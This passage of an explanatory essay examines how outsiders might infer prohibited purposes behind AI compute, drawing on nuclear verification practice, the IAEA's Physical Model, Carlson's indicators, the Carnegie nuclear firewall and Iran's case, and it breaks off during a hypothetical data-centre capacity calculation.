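# Inferring Prohibited Intent Behind Ambiguous AI Work from Circumstantial Indicators

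## Why the purpose of AI work often has to be inferred

Some laws and agreements forbid an activity only when it serves certain purposes. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country without nuclear weapons may enrich uranium to fuel power stations but not to make a bomb. Export laws often let a company sell a machine tool to a car maker but not to a missile factory. Outsiders checking compliance can seldom observe the purpose directly, so they infer it from circumstances such as a facility's size, funding, purchases, hiring and secrecy. Nuclear inspectors and export-control officials have done this for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same difficulty, because identical chips, data and training methods can serve a permitted or a prohibited programme. What counts as prohibited depends on the rule, and many of the rules under discussion for AI are still only proposals.

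Suppose a company opens a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. Its declared purpose is to rent out computing capacity and run trained AI models for customers. A rival government suspects that the company is also using the chips to train a model that an agreement forbids.

That government can see a good deal, but not the computation itself. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, judge sites of this size hard to hide because of their footprint and power consumption, and because many already appear in public reports. They think intelligence services can probably find sites a tenth as large, are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expect serious difficulty below 100. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, lists what a monitor might ask for before deciding whether a training run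 had stayed within a limit, nearly all of which is inside the building: how many chips the site holds, how they are connected, how busy they are, what crosses the network, and what the workload is.

The purpose of AI work is even harder to determine because a large cluster could finish a prohibited training run between ordinary jobs, at a site that serves customers the rest of the year. Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. They calculate that 16 H100 chips at half their top speed would need two years to reach that limit. At the same efficiency, 100,000 chips would need about three hours, or twelve days for a run a hundred times larger.

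### Capability and intent

Most of what outsiders can measure about a facility bears on what it could do, rather than what the people in charge of it intend to do. An honest owner may have no way to prove their intentions.

The American space shuttle is a good example. In 1978 and 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Vaynman and Volpe recount from the archives in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans considered it a civilian vehicle and promised never to use it as a weapon. But a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and American officials struggled to find any provision that would let Moscow check the promise. The talks stalled over disputes like this.

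Nuclear officials faced the same problem earlier. A senior American official wrote in 1967 that a government could often locate another country's nuclear facilities on its own, but that what went on inside them was "usually impossible to determine without inspection". Intent can also change after the inspectors leave, and some governments keep open the option of building weapons, a policy known as hedging.

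### Distinguishability and integration

Almost every technology has both civilian and military applications, so the label "dual-use" alone does not help much. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, who study arms control, replace it with two scales.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It can be judged by whether the two versions look different, whether they are developed separately, whether their owners deploy them differently, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. Long-range rockets became more distinguishable within a decade. In the early 1960s, Soviet space launchers and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so when Washington proposed a missile freeze, it asked for on-site inspections of both missile and space facilities. Moscow refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles sat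 in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. Washington dropped its demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed to limits.

Other historians credit better spy satellites for that success. Vaynman and Volpe accept that satellites helped, but point to a 1971 estimate in which American intelligence told the two programmes apart by their boosters and launch facilities. Better satellites would have helped less if the two programmes had used identical rockets.

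The rocket case also shows why low distinguishability pushes states towards either better intelligence or more intrusive inspection. A photograph of a shipyard is enough to tell a warship from a freighter because they look so different. But when the forbidden activity looks like the permitted one, a cheat can work in plain sight, and more photographs of the outside add little. An outsider then has to collect other kinds of information covertly, which is expensive and often fails, or get the owner to allow an inspection.

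Whether the owner will agree depends on the other scale, integration, which is how widely a technology is used across a country's armed forces and economy. Inspecting a technology with a narrow use reveals little about anything else. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no security fears beyond the civil nuclear programme, and the non-proliferation treaty included inspections. Inspecting a widely used technology can expose weapons and products unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control. In their review of 24 weapons technologies since the sixteenth century, cyber weapons, modern drones and space systems after 1970 fall into this zone, and none has produced an agreement. The one treaty they find there, the Biological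 Weapons Convention, has no verification protocol.

### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, with any signs of its end use hidden in code that outsiders cannot read. This is an extrapolation, because their data set covers weapons and weapon platforms but leaves out components and enabling technologies such as microprocessors, which AI resembles more closely.

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) gives a finer-grained answer for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. Hickey, who was at OpenAI when he wrote the paper, agrees that these models are highly integrated and that their distinguishability is relatively low, but he finds that it varies between stages of development. He rates it very low for algorithms, low for training data, and low to medium for compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs the models.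 He rates it high for military hardware with a model inside, because equipment such as a missile battery is still recognisable as military. Conversion is cheap in the middle of the process, because fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on specialised data, can turn a civilian model towards military work at far less than the cost of the original training.

Hickey thinks compute is the input most worth monitoring. Power demand, cooling water and waste heat might show from a distance that a site is training a large model, but they would not show what the model is for. Hickey expects chips inside weapons to look different from data-centre chips, since soldiers need durability more than speed, but he concedes that the difference may disappear for military research and for processing intelligence data. In those cases, he writes, inferring intent "is highly contextual and requires significant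 information about the actor using the chip". That information has to come from the other indicators.

Others are more hopeful about verification. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes a cluster of thousands of advanced chips as a physical industrial installation that draws power, needs cooling and depends on a concentrated supply chain. A large training run also takes coordination, and it can leave evidence before the model is finished. Scher and colleagues likewise base their proposal on the fact that few firms can make the chips. On this view, AI work is easier to verify than biological weapons work, and is closer to missile silos in that respect.

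Optimists such as Daley are probably right that outsiders can detect a large cluster and, if inspectors get inside, measure how much it computes. But Daley notes that the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. He also expects states to resist inspections, since an inspector who checks the workload may learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing power and which sites support national-security work. An owner who fears this will offer less data, which makes the other side more doubtful and more inclined to demand access. If they can't agree, outsiders have to infer the cluster's purpose from intelligence and circumstantial signs.

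### Rules that ask about purpose and rules that do not

How much the purpose of AI work matters depends on the wording of the rule. A speed limit applies whatever the driver's reason for speeding, and a treaty can work the same way.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement of this sort, led by the United States and China. It aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks, until they can do so safely. States would ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and every run above 10²³ FLOP that further trains an existing model. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need a report in advance, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and techniques from an approved list. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips,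 which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to monitoring. Scher and colleagues call these numbers their best guesses. The limits are strict enough to rule out training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the proposed ceiling.

Under the draft, unauthorised development over the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An inspector who finds such a run therefore does not need to establish its purpose.

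Rules like this catch harmless work, which is why Hickey calls control of compute a coarse tool, and they miss dangerous work that needs less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the ceiling four years from now would match one 81 times its size today. Daley adds that models can gain abilities by using more computation when they answer questions, without a new training run.

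Fixing either weakness makes purpose matter again. To spare harmless work, the draft allows exemptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medicine, so someone has to judge whether a very large medical training run is really medical. To stop progress through better methods, it restricts research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence, while permitting research on particular applications. It also restricts training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the computing limits. No instrument can measure whether work meets either description, so the proposed checks gather circumstantial evidence through interviews with researchers, tracking of where former AI researchers work, and auditors inside organisations whose projects are hard to tell from forbidden ones.

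Bans on weapons work depend even more openly on purpose. The protocol against blinding lasers covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, but still allows armies to use lasers that dazzle temporarily. CNAS, a Washington think tank, concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible and that limits on specific uses have better prospects. That may well be right, but an outsider inspecting a data centre would find little to show whether such limits were being kept. Vaynman and Volpe suggest policing behaviour instead of possession, but admit that other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

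Even a rule with a numerical limit can leave outsiders unsure of the facts. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven, partly because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests.

### What one sign is worth

An indicator here is an observable fact that is more likely if a programme has a prohibited purpose than if it does not. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the fact in a prohibited programme divided by the probability of seeing it in a permitted one. A fact with a ratio of 1 is worthless as evidence. For example, a seismic trace that earthquakes and explosions produce equally often cannot help tell them apart, however alarming it looks. Owning a great many AI chips may have a ratio close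 to 1 among large cloud companies, because all of them own many.

The ratio needs something to work on, and that is the base rate, the share of comparable programmes that are prohibited before anyone considers the evidence about this one. Bayes' rule joins the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are another way of writing a probability. A 5% chance that a programme is prohibited means 1 prohibited programme for every 19 permitted ones, or odds of 1 to 19.

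Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of comparable programmes are prohibited, and that a certain sign appears in 60% of prohibited programmes and 20% of permitted ones. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 20 = 3, so seeing the sign raises the odds that a programme is prohibited from 1:19 to 3:19, which is a probability of 3 in 22, or about 14%. Among 1,000 programmes, 50 are prohibited and 30 of those show the sign, while 950 are permitted and 190 of those show it. An analyst who investigates all 220 programmes with the sign will find that 190 are permitted.

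The sign nearly triples the probability that the programme is prohibited, but it is still low. The same sign would raise a base rate of 1% to about 3%, and a base rate of 30% to 56%. The absence of a sign is also evidence. Prohibited programmes lack this one 40% of the time and permitted programmes 80% of the time, so its absence halves the odds and lowers the original 5% to about 2.6%.

The base rate is hard to estimate for AI. No agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose is in force, so there is no record of violators to count. An analyst has to pick a comparison group, such as all large data centres or only those that a government owns, and two careful analysts who pick differently will draw different conclusions from the same sign. With a likelihood ratio, they can at least argue about the sign separately from their initial suspicion.

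Raising a 5% suspicion to an even chance would take a likelihood ratio of 19. A sign present in 60% of prohibited programmes, for example, would have to appear in only about 3% of permitted ones. Single signs that specific to prohibited work are probably rare, so analysts look for several and then have to check whether each one adds evidence beyond the others.

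## How nuclear inspectors and analysts list and weigh signs of weapons intent

Before analysts can apply a likelihood ratio, someone has to decide which facts count as signs and roughly how much weight each deserves. Nuclear specialists have tried to write those decisions down so that two analysts looking at the same country would reach similar conclusions.

Most of the difficulty for inspectors and analysts comes from two technologies. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily. The same machines that enrich uranium to the 3 to 5% normal in power-station fuel can enrich it to the much higher level a bomb needs. Reprocessing extracts plutonium, the other bomb material, from used reactor fuel. A government can have civil reasons for owning either kind of plant, so analysts also look for weaponisation, the work of turning the material into a bomb, which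 involves detonators, shaped explosives and computer models of the blast.

### The IAEA's Physical Model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites under agreements with governments. Until 1991 its inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. That changed after undeclared material and facilities were discovered in Iraq, as Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues describe in *IAEA Safeguards*. In December 1993 the agency began a reform called Programme 93+2. One result was the Physical Model, an internal encyclopaedia of the steps that lead from raw uranium to weapons-usable material. *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value to the IAEA* (Reed and Feldman, 2021) explains how the model works and proposes changes to it.

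The Physical Model has a volume for each stage of the process and a chapter for each technique, which lists the equipment, materials and methods that go with it. IAEA staff and outside consultants grade each item as a strong, medium or weak indicator according to how specific it is to that one step. Uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants run on, gets a low grade because several enrichment methods and other stages of fuel production use it.

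Analysts use these entries to work out what a secret programme would look like. Hibbs and colleagues give the example of a country with a declared uranium conversion plant and a declared research reactor. The country could divert uranium from the plant, make it into targets at a secret workshop, irradiate the targets in the reactor and extract the plutonium at another hidden site. Inspectors would then plan how to detect each of the four steps.

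Reed and Feldman think specificity alone is too narrow a measure. Undeclared uranium hexafluoride would alarm any inspector, even though it does not identify a particular process, so they propose a second grade for relevance to nuclear work in general. They would also grade how necessary an item is. Centrifuge rotors can be made of maraging steel or carbon fibre, so a country could do without either one. The stage of the project matters too. A filament-winding machine is a sign that someone is making centrifuge parts, but nobody would expect one in a working enrichment plant.

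All of these grades connect an object to a process, and the process may be legal. Finding centrifuge rotors in a country with a declared centrifuge plant only confirms known activity. In a country that has declared no enrichment, the same rotors suggest work that its government should have reported, and inspectors can pursue that without a theory of motive. The duty to declare therefore removes much of the need to judge intent.

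The grades also stay the same however many signs appear together. In *Toward a Nuclear Firewall* (2017), a study for the American think tank the Carnegie Endowment, Dalton, Hoffman and colleagues criticise the Physical Model for offering no way to weigh unrelated signs together. They add that the grades are partly subjective and depend on a country's economic circumstances.

### Carlson's nine indicators

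Carlson, in *"Peaceful" Nuclear Programs and the Problem of Nuclear Latency*, wrote a much shorter list for a different question: whether a programme that a government calls peaceful is really meant to produce weapons, or to keep the option open. Carlson was a counselor at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation. His nine indicators are:

1. An enrichment or reprocessing programme out of proportion to the country's nuclear power programme.
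2. Stockpiles of sensitive material beyond demonstrated civil needs.
3. Illicit purchases of nuclear material, equipment or technology.
4. Types of facility, or unusual ways of running them, that would help in making weapons.
5. Violations of inspection agreements, or poor cooperation with inspectors.
6. Apparent weaponisation work.
7. Development of missiles or other systems able to deliver a nuclear weapon.
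8. A location in a region of tension, or another strategic reason to want the bomb.
9. Military involvement in running a "civil" programme.

Carlson treats any one of these as a warning and a combination as grounds for serious concern. Iran, he writes, would fail every one.

He gives reasons for most of them. He argues, for example, that a legitimate civil programme would not rely on illicit purchases because the costs and the damage to its reputation would be too great. He bases the eighth indicator partly on history. The IAEA had by then found six states in breach of their safeguards agreements, four of them in the Middle East if Libya is counted as part of the region.

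The rule is harder to apply because innocent countries also show some of the signs. Carlson says, under his fifth indicator, that a country with nothing to hide has no convincing reason to refuse the additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. He counted five treaty members with nuclear programmes but no nuclear weapons that had refused it: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Syria and Venezuela. Of these, only Syria was among the six states found in breach. One in five is well above the rate among all the treaty's members, so refusal is probably some evidence against a country, but one case is too few to measure how strong that evidence is.

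Japan is also an awkward case for Carlson's list of nine signs. He considers its commitment against nuclear weapons longstanding and strong. Yet Japan faces a nuclear-armed North Korea, and some commentators regard its space rockets as a missile capability, so a suspicious analyst could find two of the nine signs, which is already a combination. Carlson answers that other facts count against suspicion, such as Japan's alliance with the United States, which reduces its motive to build a bomb and gives an ally some oversight. But his list doesn't include reassuring facts like these.

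He also warns that seeing few signs should not reassure analysts. Weaponisation is hard to detect, and the only visible sign that a government is hedging may be an enrichment or reprocessing programme with no clear civil justification.

### The nuclear firewall

Dalton and colleagues spent six years trying to build something more systematic. The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines neither a nuclear weapon nor the evidence that would show a country is seeking one. Working with specialists from countries with and without the bomb, they designed what they call a nuclear firewall, a framework for separating weapons work from peaceful work. Its users judge a programme by five Cs:

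- Correctness: whether the government's declarations are accurate.
- Completeness: whether the declarations leave anything out.
- Compatibility: whether each activity fits its declared purpose in scale, timing and cost.
- Cohesion: whether separate activities connect to form most of the known steps towards a bomb.
- Consistency: whether the programme has the usual features of a credible civil one, in areas such as safety, security and liability for accidents.

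The IAEA already checks correctness and completeness. The Carnegie team added the other three.

Analysts then colour each activity, and the programme as a whole. Green means peaceful, and yellow means dual-use. Red means that an activity is useful only for weapons, or that a programme's activities together fit weapons work much better than anything else. For example, milling plutonium into shells and modifying a missile to carry a nuclear warhead are both red. The colours also show how a programme is changing, so a rising number of yellow activities is a reason for concern even if none is red. A government can move a red activity back to yellow by giving a good enough explanation.

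Unlike the Physical Model, the firewall lets signs count for more together than separately. Hydrodynamic codes, which simulate how materials move under extreme pressure, have uses in astrophysics and in designing conventional warheads, but Dalton and colleagues put them in the red category when they are linked to calculations of how neutrons spread. They identified other telling pairs but withheld the details.

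Their most useful idea is to count what a suspect programme lacks. They compare it with a template they drew up of the technical, legal and institutional practices that virtually all genuine nuclear power programmes share. Civil uses often impose demands that a weapons programme can ignore, such as certification, product liability and marketing. A reactor that supposedly makes medical isotopes should have quality control and arrangements for delivering the isotopes to hospitals. A civil space programme should have ground stations to receive data from its satellites.

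Finding no sign of weapons work does not clear a country. Centrifuge plants are easy to hide, and a government can obtain bomb material late, even from abroad, so Dalton and colleagues do not treat a lack of evidence about fuel production as evidence of innocence. The absence of a sign is informative only if analysts could expect to see it. They could normally expect to see a power programme's regulator or fuel plant, but not a secret workshop.

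### An enrichment plant with no fuel fabrication

Suppose a government opens an enrichment plant and says the plant will supply fuel for power stations. Reactors cannot burn the gas that the plant produces. A fuel fabrication plant must first turn the gas into solid fuel and load it into rods, and the country does not have one.

Enrichment starts as yellow under the firewall. Analysts first test the plant against its declared purpose. They check whether the country has nuclear power stations running or planned, and how highly the plant enriches uranium. Anything above 20% is a particularly serious sign. They compare output with fuel needs. Dalton and colleagues consider the commercial case weak for a country with fewer than ten nuclear power stations, and Carlson would want about twenty. Analysts also consider when the country will need fuel, because one that needs none for many years can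 do its research with less than about 100 grams of enriched uranium.

The missing fabrication plant counts against the declared purpose because the product can't reach a reactor. It can only pile up, go abroad or return to the centrifuges for further enrichment. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a government plan to build the plant next or a foreign company's contract to make the fuel. Analysts can check by asking for the contract, the construction plans or the licence to make that type of fuel.

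Analysts then look at the rest of the programme. An independent regulator, formal safety reviews and published plans make it look more like a civil programme. A government weakens that resemblance if it hides sites that other countries leave open, or puts fuel production ahead of building power stations. Analysts also check whether the plant is connected to other work, such as implosion tests using heavy metals or the design of a missile's re-entry vehicle.

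If the country is doing none of that other work, the programme stays yellow, and the sensible response is to ask questions. If it is doing several of those activities, the programme turns red. The government could also reduce concern by sending its enriched uranium abroad to be made into fuel, or by accepting wider inspections.

Actual cases are less clear. The IAEA (2011) reported that Iran had a fuel manufacturing plant, had begun testing a prototype fuel rod from it in a research reactor, and was installing equipment to make that reactor's fuel. An analyst would have to decide whether these activities were the start of a fuel industry or too little to explain Iran's uranium enrichment.

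Dalton and colleagues accept that the firewall will raise some false alarms, since an alarm is meant to start a conversation, not to justify punishment by itself. They also tried to make it neutral between countries, but this is open to challenge because some of its contextual signs, such as international isolation and a lasting conflict with another state, come close to identifying particular countries. They refined the method against historical cases and built a scoring algorithm, which they describe as a proof of concept that still needs rigorous statistical work. A government that knew the template could also build a token fuel factory, though that would cost money and give inspectors another place to examine.

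### Iran's "possible military dimensions"

The longest public test of this kind of reasoning concerns Iran. From 2002 the IAEA grew more worried that organisations linked to Iran's military were doing undisclosed nuclear work. In 2005 it learned of documents from a member state that described a uranium-processing project called "green salt", tests of high explosives, and the redesign of a missile's re-entry vehicle to carry a new payload. Iran responded in 2008 with a 117-page assessment that confirmed some of the names, places and organisations but dismissed the allegations as based on forged documents and fabricated data.

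In November 2011 the IAEA published its evidence in an annex with twelve sections, covering four kinds of activity:

- Military-linked people and organisations had tried, sometimes successfully, to buy nuclear and dual-use equipment.
- Iran had tried to develop undeclared ways of producing nuclear material.
- It had obtained information on developing nuclear weapons from a clandestine supply network.
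- It had worked on a weapon design of its own and tested components.

Eight of the annex's twelve sections cover the design work, so most of the annex falls outside the fuel production that the Physical Model covers. The IAEA said that some of the activities also had civilian uses but that others were specific to nuclear weapons. It judged the information credible overall because independent sources agreed on the technical content, the people and organisations involved, and the dates. It concluded that the activities had formed a structured programme until the end of 2003 and that some might still be going on.

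Four years later, the IAEA reassessed the same twelve areas in its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015). After receiving written explanations from Iran, meeting its experts and visiting sites, inspectors assessed each area separately and then looked at how the information fitted together over time.

Some suspicions about Iran's nuclear work weakened over time. In 2011 inspectors had measured 19.8 kg less natural uranium at one laboratory than the 270.7 kg that Iran had declared. The IAEA re-evaluated the information in 2014 and decided that the difference was within the normal uncertainty of such measurements. It found no sign of a secret fuel cycle beyond the activities that Iran had declared late. Questions about purchasing remained open. Iran said that it had enquired about a high-speed camera for a conventional purpose and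 had never bought one. It denied that a named company had tried to buy high-speed switches. The IAEA had received no new information on purchasing since 2011.

Iran also denied that any coordinated weapons programme had existed, although it confirmed much of what the agency knew about the organisations involved. The IAEA concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisational structure "suitable for the coordination" of work relevant to a nuclear explosive device, and that some work continued afterwards without coordination. The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program* reprints the agency's overall conclusion that the work had not advanced beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills. The agency reported no credible indications of such work after 2009, and none that Iran had diverted nuclear material in connection with these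 activities.

Closer examination therefore supported the finding about the years before 2003 but not the 2011 suspicion that work had continued. Even after thirteen years, with documents, interviews and site visits, the IAEA reported what Iran had done and when, but made no formal finding about why.

### The dispute over the state-level concept

Much of the evidence about Iran came from sources other than its own declarations, including other governments. IAEA member states have argued about how far inspectors should use such information in judging any country.

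The IAEA uses the term "state-level concept" for assessing a country as a whole instead of one facility at a time. It first used the term in its safeguards report for 2004, though Hibbs and colleagues say it had worked this way since the mid-1990s. In 2012 several states objected that they had no clear description of the concept and that the agency's Board of Governors needed to discuss it. Critics were particularly concerned about the use of country-specific factors and of information from open sources and other governments. Some feared the approach would lead to biased and politically motivated conclusions. This fear is reasonable, because a government that supplies intelligence may be a rival of the country it accuses, and the accused may never see the original evidence.

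The IAEA replied with a report in August 2013 and a longer one a year later. It said that its goals were the same for every country with a comprehensive agreement: to detect undeclared nuclear material or activity anywhere in the country, undeclared production at declared sites, and diversion of declared material. Only the detailed targets would vary. It limited the country-specific factors to six:

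- the type of safeguards agreement and the IAEA's past conclusions;
- the country's fuel cycle and technical capacity;
- the quality of its system for accounting for nuclear material;
- the way specific safeguards measures are applied there;
- the country's cooperation with the agency;
- the IAEA's own experience in the country.

The IAEA also said that its analysis focused on nuclear material and involved no judgement about whether a country intended to pursue a weapon. Its six factors leave out hostile relations with other states, which Carlson and the Carnegie team both consider. This omits some potentially useful evidence but makes the agency's conclusions easier to defend to countries that suspect bias.

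In 2015 the IAEA's General Conference called for strict adherence to existing agreements and for consultation with each country on its safeguards plan, but the argument has continued. Hibbs and colleagues, who are Russian and Western specialists, complain that the two reports did not explain in detail how the agency's evaluation teams avoid error and bias. Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues (2019), in *IAEA Safeguards*, a study for Sweden's radiation safety authority, describe renewed challenges to the agency's right to check that declarations are complete and to investigate signs of weaponisation. They want the IAEA and its members to rebut challenges that have no legal basis.

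### What a template for AI would need

An AI counterpart to the Physical Model would probably be the easiest part to write. Engineers could list the physical signs of a large training run, such as power use and cooling, and grade each by how specific it is to training. The list would suit a rule that sets a numerical limit and requires declarations, such as the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

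Rules about purpose would need something closer to the firewall, and two of its main parts do not exist for AI. One is a standard pattern of civil use. Dalton and colleagues could describe a normal nuclear power programme because nearly all such programmes have similar regulators, safety rules and fuel arrangements. Cloud companies, chatbot developers, drug firms and universities all run AI chips, but at very different scales and with different degrees of secrecy, and their practices change quickly. Even for nuclear technology, which has fewer uses than AI, Dalton and colleagues warn that covering every plausible civil explanation would take experts in fields from oil drilling to nuclear medicine.

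A declared purpose gives analysts something specific to check. A company that says its data centre serves customers should have contracts, prices, support staff and traffic to and from the outside world. The absence of these resembles an enrichment plant with no fuel fabrication, but it is a weaker sign. A trained model is useful to its owner straight away, whereas enriched uranium must be made into fuel before a power station can use it. An honest developer might train models for a long time before selling anything, or use them only for its own research.

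The other missing part is a list of activities that serve only the prohibited purpose. Milling a plutonium shell has almost no innocent explanation, but few steps in AI development are as distinctive. Hickey, for example, rated military equipment containing a model as easy to recognise, and algorithms, data and chips as much harder. Testing a model inside a weapon would be a clear sign of military use, but it happens late in development, and many rules would allow it. The list would also depend on the rule, because proposed AI rules range from bans on superintelligence to limits on particular weapons, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty is aimed at one kind of object, a nuclear explosive.

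Someone would then have to test the template. The Carnegie team refined the firewall using past nuclear programmes whose purpose historians now know fairly well. AI has no comparable set of cases, so the first weights would come from expert judgement, and nobody would yet know how often they were wrong.

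## Capacity larger than the declared civilian need

The first of Carlson's nine indicators is an enrichment programme out of proportion to a country's power stations, and it is also the easiest to quantify. Analysts compare estimates of how much a plant can produce with estimates of how much its declared purpose requires. If the plant can produce far more than the country needs, its government should explain the excess capacity.

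Outsiders can try to make the same comparison for AI by estimating how many chips a company's stated purpose should require. But that depends on a reliable figure for the need, which is much harder to find for AI than for uranium.

### Counting the reactors

Enrichment separates uranium-235 from the heavier uranium mixed with it. Engineers measure this work in separative work units (SWU), and a plant's capacity is the number of SWU it can perform in a year. Carlson reports a general view in the industry that an enrichment programme pays only if it supplies at least 20 reactors, which takes about 3 million SWU a year, or about 150,000 per reactor.

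Iranian spokesmen had talked of building an enrichment capacity of 1 million SWU a year. Iran had one power reactor running, at Bushehr, and Russia supplied its fuel. The planned capacity was a third of what the industry considers economic, but more than six times what Bushehr would use.

This calculation is persuasive because both of its figures are fairly firm. Power reactors are few, large and public, and each burns a predictable amount of fuel. Uranium enriched to 3 to 5% has hardly any other use. A country with few reactors can also buy enrichment on the world market, and Carlson thinks few national plants could compete with that on cost. He also says that developing the technology from scratch is very expensive and that the specialised parts are hard to obtain. If a government goes ahead anyway, analysts can reasonably ask what the extra spending is for.

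A government may want the extra capacity so that it doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. Carlson accepts that every country wants energy security, though he thinks shared fuel plants and international supply guarantees would provide it more safely. A government may also be building ahead of reactors it has planned, or hoping to export. Some countries that nobody now accuses of seeking a bomb would fail the test too. Carlson counts eight countries without nuclear weapons that have shown they can enrich uranium. Three of them, Argentina, Australia and Brazil, have far fewer than 20 reactors.

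The test can also miss plants that are small by commercial standards. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* put Iran's installed capacity at about 58,800 SWU a year, of which about 43,800 was in use. At 150,000 SWU per reactor, even the full capacity would have met only two-fifths of one reactor's needs, so an analyst looking for excess would have found none.

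Iran's enrichment capacity was too small to fuel Bushehr and, by the standard of Dalton and colleagues, far too large for research alone. Iran could say that it was partway to a bigger plant. That is possible, but the explanation depends on plans for reactors that did not yet exist.

### How scale shortens the warning

Capacity also determines how quickly a government could make bomb material if it decided to. The time needed is the amount of work divided by the plant's yearly capacity.

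The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and other powers capped Iran's enrichment capacity at about 5,000 SWU a year, compared with the planned 1 million. Carlson estimates that enriching enough uranium for one weapon would take 12 months under that cap. The planned plant would have 200 times the capacity, so he says it could do this in as little as two days. Inspectors might notice at once, but he doubts that governments could agree on a response before the material was ready.

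A large plant is therefore a concern even if its owner is sincere today. Carlson objects to national enrichment plants partly because a country's circumstances can change long after it has built one.

The starting material matters as much as the size of the plant. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms for every atom of uranium-235. At 5% enrichment that falls to 20, so the plant has removed most of the unwanted atoms. Carlson calculates that uranium at 5% is about 70% of the way to weapons grade, and uranium just under 20% about 90% of the way.

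Uranium enriched to 60% needs very little further enrichment for use in weapons. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* estimates that 480 to 768 SWU would turn 168 to 269 kg of it into material for five to eight weapons. The centrifuges that Iran was known to be operating could have done this in two weeks or less, though that is a theoretical minimum and excludes the time needed to turn the gas into metal parts. This is about 96 SWU per weapon, compared with roughly 5,000 implied by Carlson's figures for the 2015 deal. The two estimates may assume different amounts of uranium per bomb, but that could not explain a fiftyfold gap. A stockpile at 60% can shorten the warning more than a much larger plant can.

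### Iran's enrichment in late 2026

Outsiders can no longer measure Iran's capacity with any confidence. In June 2025 a 12-day Israeli and American bombing campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except possibly one, at Isfahan. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran declared that plant to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning and they have never seen the plant. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where it was or whether it held any nuclear material.

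The United States and Israel began a second round of strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. According to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*, IAEA head Rafael Grossi later told the UN Security Council that his agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged nuclear sites.

Some equipment may have survived the strikes. Iran Watch notes that nearly 4,000 advanced centrifuges were installed but idle at the end of May 2025, which made them less vulnerable to the strikes' indirect effects. Inspectors have not been able to monitor Iran's centrifuge production since early 2021. Iran Watch calculates that if Iran made 10% more machines than it installed at declared sites, it would have more than 1,300 spare advanced centrifuges. No one has shown that Iran made these extra machines, and other kinds of evidence would be needed to show whether any are running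 at a hidden site.

The clearest mismatch between Iran's capacity and its declared civilian need is now its uranium stockpile. Before the June 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports that the running reactor at Bushehr uses fuel enriched to 4.5%. Grossi said the stockpile would be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them, but that this did not mean it had one. IAEA guidelines call for checking such material every month, but inspectors have been unable to verify it since the strikes. Iran maintains that its programme is peaceful.

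### The same sum for a data centre

Suppose the company with 100,000 H100 chips now makes a more specific declaration, that the chips run AI models for customers and together handle 1 trillion tokens a day. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, each usually a short word or part of a longer one. All figures in this example are hypothetical.

One trillion tokens a day is about 11.6 million tokens a second. If each chip handles 1,000 tokens a second, the company needs about 11,600 chips. It owns more than eight times that number, which looks suspicious by the standards of the enrichment test.

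The result depends on assumptions that an outsider can't easily check. A larger model might run at only 300 tokens a second per chip. Faults, maintenance and half-full batches of requests might leave each chip doing useful work only half the time. Traffic in the busiest hour might be twice the daily average, and the company needs enough chips for that hour. The table adds these changes one at a time.

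| Assumption | Chips needed | Compared with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens a second per chip | 11,600 | More than 8 times too many |
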